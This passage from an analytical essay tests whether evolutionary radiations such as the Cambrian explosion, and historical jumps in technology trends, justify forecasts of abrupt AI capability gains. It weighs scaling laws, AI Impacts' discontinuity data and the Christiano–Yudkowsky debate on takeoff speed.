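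### Compute, data and methods

AI researchers can test directly whether an ability needs several inputs together by changing one input at a time. A full test would require training eight models, one for each combination of old and new compute, data and method. If the ability needs all three new inputs, only the model with all three will have it. If the inputs are substitutes, each new one will bring some gain even when the other two are old.

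The choice of score could easily mislead the researchers. Suppose the old inputs give 80 percent accuracy per step, and each of the three new inputs adds 6 percentage points, regardless of which others are present. On tasks that require 20 correct steps, the success rate is about 1 percent with no new inputs, 5 percent with one, 19 percent with two and 67 percent with all three. Someone who saw only the success rates would conclude that the inputs depended heavily on one another, although each added the same amount to accuracy. The test therefore also needs a continuous measure, such as accuracy per step.

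Existing results suggest that the inputs can substitute for one another within limits. Compute-equivalent gain, for example, is a meaningful measure only if an older method could catch up with enough extra compute. But in the small models studied by Zhao and colleagues, extra width never made up for having only one layer, and in those studied by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning could not make up for missing pretraining data. In each case, both inputs seem to have been necessary.

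Scaling laws show how one input can stop making up for another. A common version separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Increasing a model's size reduces only the term with N, so a shortage of data eventually limits the gains from size. Researchers at Google DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022, and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024. For a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the corrected fit implies that unlimited size would reduce the loss by about 0.06, compared with about 0.08 for ten times as much data.

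Reasoning models offer another test. If developers had surplus compute that only the new method could use, those with the largest surplus should have gained most from adopting it. If the method mainly substituted for compute, the gains should instead have been largest for developers with the least compute. Researchers could compare each developer's last ordinary model with its first reasoning model on the same questions, but they would have to adjust for how much reinforcement learning each developer did, which most have not disclosed.

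### Whether such an account predicts anything

One objection to explanations with many causes is that they can be made to fit any evidence, and so predict nothing. A diagram of ten factors has 90 possible one-way arrows between them, and a defender can add another arrow whenever a fossil's date doesn't fit. Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, argues that scientists rarely reject hypotheses about particular past events because a prediction failed, and often accept them without any successful prediction. If so, scientists might keep a loosely specified cascade of causes for a long time, however poorly it fits the evidence.

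The best reply is that each arrow implies an order of events, since a cause cannot come after its effect. The order of events cast doubt on the idea that the flooding of the continents was the trigger. Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* adds that narratives about the past face stricter constraints as scientists learn more about the causes at work.

Rival accounts with several causes can also make different predictions. The "Savannah" hypothesis of Budd and Jensen holds that early bilaterians diversified by exploiting scattered patches of food, including the buried remains of Ediacaran organisms. Schiffbauer and colleagues think that worm-like animals helped to displace Ediacaran organisms. They point out that the Savannah hypothesis predicts trails close to Ediacaran fossils and no crisis among Ediacaran organisms before the Cambrian. Trails and Ediacaran fossils rarely occur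 together, and many of the typical Ediacaran forms are missing from the last few million years of the Ediacaran period. The rarity of trails near the fossils is the weaker evidence, because trails and soft bodies may preserve best under different conditions.

Statistical methods can test some of the causal arrows too. *Causality from palaeontological time series* reviews three such methods. One of them, transfer entropy, measures how much the past of one series, such as sea level, improves predictions of another, such as the number of genera, compared with using the second series' past alone. These methods work best on long, well-dated records, which are scarce for the early Cambrian, and their results can be misleading if a hidden factor drives both series.

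Comparing seas would test the cascade's geological part more directly. If burrowers, predators and shelled animals diversified just as early and quickly in seas that received little extra phosphate or calcium, the cascade would not need those inputs.

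## From evolutionary radiations to AI, premise by premise

Even a well-tested account of the Cambrian would only be about animals. Getting from there to AI takes several more steps, and the argument is strongest in this form:

1. Some radiations were abrupt.
2. An identifiable mechanism made them abrupt.
3. AI development contains the same mechanism.
4. AI development is now in the range where this mechanism produces jumps.
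5. Abrupt gains in AI capability are therefore likely.

The second and fourth steps must refer to the same mechanism. Oxygen may explain the Cambrian explosion and self-improvement may speed up AI, but these are different mechanisms, so the first claim would not support the second.

Small doubts about each premise can make it unlikely that all four are true. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41 percent. Abrupt gains could still have other causes. If the chance of abrupt gains is 90 percent when all four premises are true and 30 percent otherwise, the overall chance is about 55 percent (0.41 × 0.9 + 0.59 × 0.3).

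The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean a jump from fairly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones, which Ben Garfinkel called "sudden emergence", according to a wiki page of that title. Or it could mean explosive change after such systems exist. A feedback loop in AI research can't start without capable systems, so it mainly supports the second reading.

### Lineages that never radiated

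The first premise is fairly safe, since the spread of bilaterian body plans still looks abrupt. But biologists choose radiations to study for their size, and pay less attention to lineages that had the same traits and stayed small. Large surviving groups also tend to have diversified quickly at first, whatever the cause.

Suppose 100 lineages out of 1,000 evolve a trait. Ten of those 100 radiate, and so do 9 of the other 900. The trait raises the chance of a radiation from 1 to 10 percent, so it is an important cause, yet nine out of ten lineages that have it never radiate. A biologist who studied only the 19 radiations would find the trait in about half of them and could not work out either percentage. Forecasting AI requires the equivalent of the 10 percent figure, because the third premise treats AI development as a lineage that already has the trait.

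Biologists have found some of these missing cases when they looked, such as the herrings with antifreeze, the velvet worms with Hox genes and the pupfishes on the islands near San Salvador.

The first premise concerns only some radiations, so a biased sample is enough to establish it. But the argument concludes that jumps are likely, and a biased sample can't show how common they are.

A different objection applies to the second premise: nobody has identified which of the thirty or more hypotheses about the Cambrian gives the mechanism. The best reply is that many of these hypotheses imply the same pattern, in which conditions accumulate during a long quiet period and change is fast once the last one is met. But this reply makes the third premise harder to defend, because anyone defending it must now show that AI development still lacks some condition and that the others are already in place.

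### Jumps in the history of technology

Technology offers a better way to estimate how common jumps are, because researchers can start from a list of trends. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, researchers examined 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it was worth:

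size of jump = (new value − last value) / (earlier rate of progress) − years since the last value

If the record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800, then it made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only 5 years, so the jump equals 95 years of extra progress.

| Size of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
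| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, and a clear break from the trend | 14 | 12 |

Some events caused jumps in several trends, so 63 events account for all 88 jumps, and ten account for the 14 in the last row. Those ten include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and an Egyptian pyramid. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 32 percent of trends in the last row is closer to an upper limit than to an average.

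Nuño Sempere tried to remove that bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had undergone a big discontinuity, and guessed that about a third of those, or 4 of the 50 (8 percent), would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard. The guess seems reasonable. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies, nearly all of which Sempere considered plausible cases of a big discontinuity, and found large, clear jumps in three.

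Either percentage is a poor guide to AI, because this measure makes jumps rare in any field already moving fast. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, where the trend rises 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The gain from the first reasoning models equaled about nine months of earlier progress, and the gain from Claude Fable 5.2 about five months, so neither would count. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known contest in 2012, but both fields changed a great deal.

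The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fits the earlier ships better.

A more useful finding for AI may be that jumps often coincide with a change in the rate of progress. Grace reports that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of this kind, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Reasoning models followed a similar pattern, with a modest jump and then a steeper trend. Grace describes the finding as a quick observation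 that still needs checking.

### Natural selection and AI developers

The third premise could fail even if AI has a counterpart to every biological cause, because AI developers do not search for improvements the way natural selection does.

One difference from evolution is that AI companies have foresight, so they can pay for years of work on a method that does not yet help. This should make accidental jumps less likely, since people look for large improvements that nobody has used, though they still miss some. AI researcher Richard Ngo notes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that the field dismissed the potential of neural networks after Minsky and Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*.

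Foresight can also make deliberate jumps more likely, because people can concentrate their effort on a distant goal. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The United States then spent the equivalent of about $23 billion on the Manhattan Project, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The project took three years to produce a weapon, and no lineage of animals could have gone that long without food for the sake of a later gain.

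The second difference is that AI training uses gradients. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a useful mutation can disappear because the animal carrying it was unlucky. In AI training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts billions of parameters together. Training in many small steps makes sudden changes in average loss less likely, but it does not prevent sudden changes in particular skills, as the Pythia experiments showed.

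Ngo also suggests that this kind of training could make jumps more likely because researchers do not design the details of a neural network or understand them well. They could therefore overlook an important idea for a long time. He thinks new ideas used to substitute for compute, because researchers built their knowledge of a subject into each program, but newer ideas mainly help developers use more compute. If so, the later researchers discover an idea, the larger the overhang of compute it will let developers use.

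The third difference is that developers choose their objective. Progress towards a chosen objective should be smoother, because people work on it continually and adopt small improvements as they come. Grace's data fit this. Trends in product features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Grace also found more jumps in secondary features than in measures of a product's main purpose.

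The German army's Paris Gun caused a jump in something the army wasn't trying to improve. In the First World War, the army wanted to hit Paris from 75 miles away, and the gun it used shot shells about 25 miles up. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 227 years in the altitude that objects had reached. By the same reasoning, jumps in AI are less likely in the abilities that developers train and measure than in abilities that come along with them. The comparison is rough, because product features also differ from other trends in ways unrelated to anyone's goals.

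The last difference is that developers can reuse what a model has learned. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, but a developer can copy a trained model in minutes, train it further or use its output to teach another model. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) makes a good objection to the idea that jumps are much more likely because one advanced system could become millions within days. All software is easy to copy, and a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse and just as widespread. Copying a model, or a rival laboratory's method, therefore amplifies an existing jump but does not create one.

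The best argument for the third premise is that none of these differences rules out an ability that needs several inputs together, or a process that speeds itself up. The differences do make AI less likely to repeat biology's particular delays. Because of them, we also can't use the length of a biological delay, or the size of a biological burst, to predict its counterpart in AI.

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

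The fourth premise is the hardest to support, because it requires knowing roughly where a threshold lies. People who make this argument about AI usually start from human evolution rather than the Cambrian. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Hard takeoff* (2008) that the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95 percent of their DNA, "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. He wrote "lightly" because the two lineages have been separate long enough to accumulate many changes. In *Cascades, cycles, insight*, he guessed that skill at modelling other minds had led to language, and language to politics.

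*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains but have the same main parts. The page compares this to nuclear fission, where a little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. But according to the page, nobody knows how far AI is from any such threshold.

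The page gives figures that count against a threshold in size alone. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase is equivalent to between five and six successive enlargements of 3.5 times. The models improved greatly over that range, but no single enlargement produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. A threshold could still lie at a larger size, or depend on something other than size.

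The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the best-known objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. Simple changes could therefore have made them much better at these things, but selection did little to favor those changes until the selection pressures shifted. Developers, by contrast, always want AI to be useful, so its usefulness should rise more continuously.

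The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Christiano's "slow takeoff" means that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Christiano still gave the faster scenario about a one in three chance.

One reply to Christiano is that culture has a threshold of its own. If people copy a skill correctly with probability p each time, the average length of the chain before an error is

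1/(1 − p)

Raising p from 90 to 95 percent doubles the average chain from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99 percent increases the average to 100. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland in support. A steady improvement in copying would then produce an abrupt gain in the value of culture, even if selection had favoured culture all along. Larger brains would also be more useful once there was more to learn from others.

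Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture and gives very rough odds that each is the most important: 40 percent that culture isn't useful until other skills are good enough, 45 percent that evolution didn't select for it, and 15 percent that it is too complex for them. The second is Christiano's explanation. The other two suggest that some jumps would occur even under steady pressure, so by Ngo's odds the human case slightly favours a real threshold.

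Culture could also explain the human jump in a way that does not carry over to AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second. That is about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Without culture, nearly all of that learning is lost at death. If culture passes on just one part in 10,000, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers have no comparable store of lost learning to recover, because they already put most of their compute into training large models. Pope concludes that this jump cannot happen again in AI, though he accepts that AI could speed up its own development in other ways.

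This is a strong argument against using the human jump as a direct precedent. But AI may have a smaller version of the same waste. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that weak long-term memory and limited ability to keep learning may be holding AI back. If a model solves a problem at work and keeps nothing from it, the next copy has to solve it again. Fixing this would probably yield far less than a 100,000-fold speed-up, since developers can already train new models on records of past work.

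Christiano's argument has also become weaker since he made it. He did not expect selection pressures to change across AI projects as a whole. Developers still wanted useful products when they moved to reasoning models, but they began to reward correct answers heavily, whereas earlier training had mostly rewarded predicting text. Progress on most of Epoch AI's measures sped up at about that time. Christiano could reply that a trend two or three times as steep is a much smaller change than the one from chimpanzees to people.

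### What radiations add about thresholds

Biologists know of many small-scale threshold effects. In guinea pigs, for instance, a small change in an underlying variable can produce an extra toe. It is much less clear how strong such effects are in macroevolution, the evolution of whole groups over millions of years. Forecasting abrupt AI gains by analogy depends on these large-scale effects.

Radiations provide some evidence that large-scale thresholds exist, such as the oxygen needs of active hunters. But these thresholds are often blurred, and a lineage can cross one long before it radiates, as the notothenioids seem to have done with antifreeze. Radiations therefore support the idea that a threshold can hold a lineage back, but give much less reason to expect a prompt jump once the lineage crosses it.

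The Cambrian also gives some support to Christiano's view of evolution. If predators drove much of the radiation, it was fast partly because selection had changed. Ngo mentions the Cambrian as a possible second case, after human intelligence, of evolution missing an important leap. But it would be a poor example if armour and speed were useless before there were predators.

The history of flight shows more precisely how a threshold can produce a jump. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' first plane flew in 1903 at about 30 miles an hour, which was also the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909. Planes then got faster every few years, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic. The first plane to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the transatlantic speed record rose in a single day by what planes had gained gradually over sixteen years.

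An AI system could have a similar advantage that one weakness keeps it from using. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough in every other respect. But people can often cover for an AI system's gaps, so it can be useful before those gaps are fixed, unlike a plane that can fly only halfway across an ocean. Ngo points out that an animal has no such help and must be good at everything it needs to survive. Jumps of this kind are therefore more likely where people can't cover for an AI system's gaps.

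The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from AI itself. Progress has recently sped up, and AI assistance may be part of the reason, but most estimates of the feedback multiplier g are still well below 1. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns on investment and state which assumptions the historical record rules out. For a threshold, this would mean stating in advance the input, the level at which the jump is expected and the jump's expected size.

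### An observer in the late Ediacaran

Imagine an observer on the seafloor 545 million years ago who understands every mechanism in biology but knows none of the quantities. She knows that hunters need more oxygen than grazers, but not how much more or how quickly oxygen is rising. She knows that predators and prey can drive each other's evolution, but not whether each new kind of animal will lead, on average, to fewer than one other kind or more than one.

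She could forecast much about the order of events. Hunters have to appear after their prey, and animals that depend on stirred mud have to appear after burrowers. If an outside limit is holding back many similar lineages, several should change at nearly the same time when it lifts. She could also expect the most different body plans to appear early, because niches will fill and development will become harder to change. Most of these forecasts would have been right.

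Her forecast of the date would be nearly useless. Suppose she thinks the radiation could begin at any moment, at a constant average rate between once in a million years and once in a billion, and she considers each factor of ten in that range equally likely. She should then give it a 19 percent chance of beginning within 2 million years, 51 percent within 20 million and 82 percent within 200 million. She can't be confident whether it will begin within any of these periods, even though the longest is a hundred times the shortest.

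She could not forecast the size of the radiation much better without knowing g. She would also have little hope of predicting which lineages would succeed. For example, little about a small stalked animal that catches food with two tentacles would suggest that its branch of the evolutionary tree will include sharks and people.

Measurements would help her with some of this. She could gradually lower the oxygen in worms' water to find the level at which they stop hunting, and test whether that level is similar across lineages. She could also count the holes in *Cloudina* tubes in each new layer of mud. But g would be hard to estimate until several rounds of change had passed, and by then the radiation would be well under way.

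People watching rockets in the early 1950s were in a much better position. Grace explains that a ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, has to travel at a certain speed to cover a given distance. For a missile launched at 45 degrees, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its average speed over the ground is

v = √(aR/2)

where R is the distance and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest Atlantic crossing, about 1,600 miles, requires roughly 7,000 knots. Anyone who saw that rockets were gaining speed faster than planes could have predicted that the record for carrying a weapon across the ocean would jump when rockets reached that speed, and by about how much. The first intercontinental missile flew in 1957, and the shortest time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Without the distance, the strength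 of gravity and the trend in rocket speeds, the same person could have predicted only that a rocket would be very fast if it ever got across.
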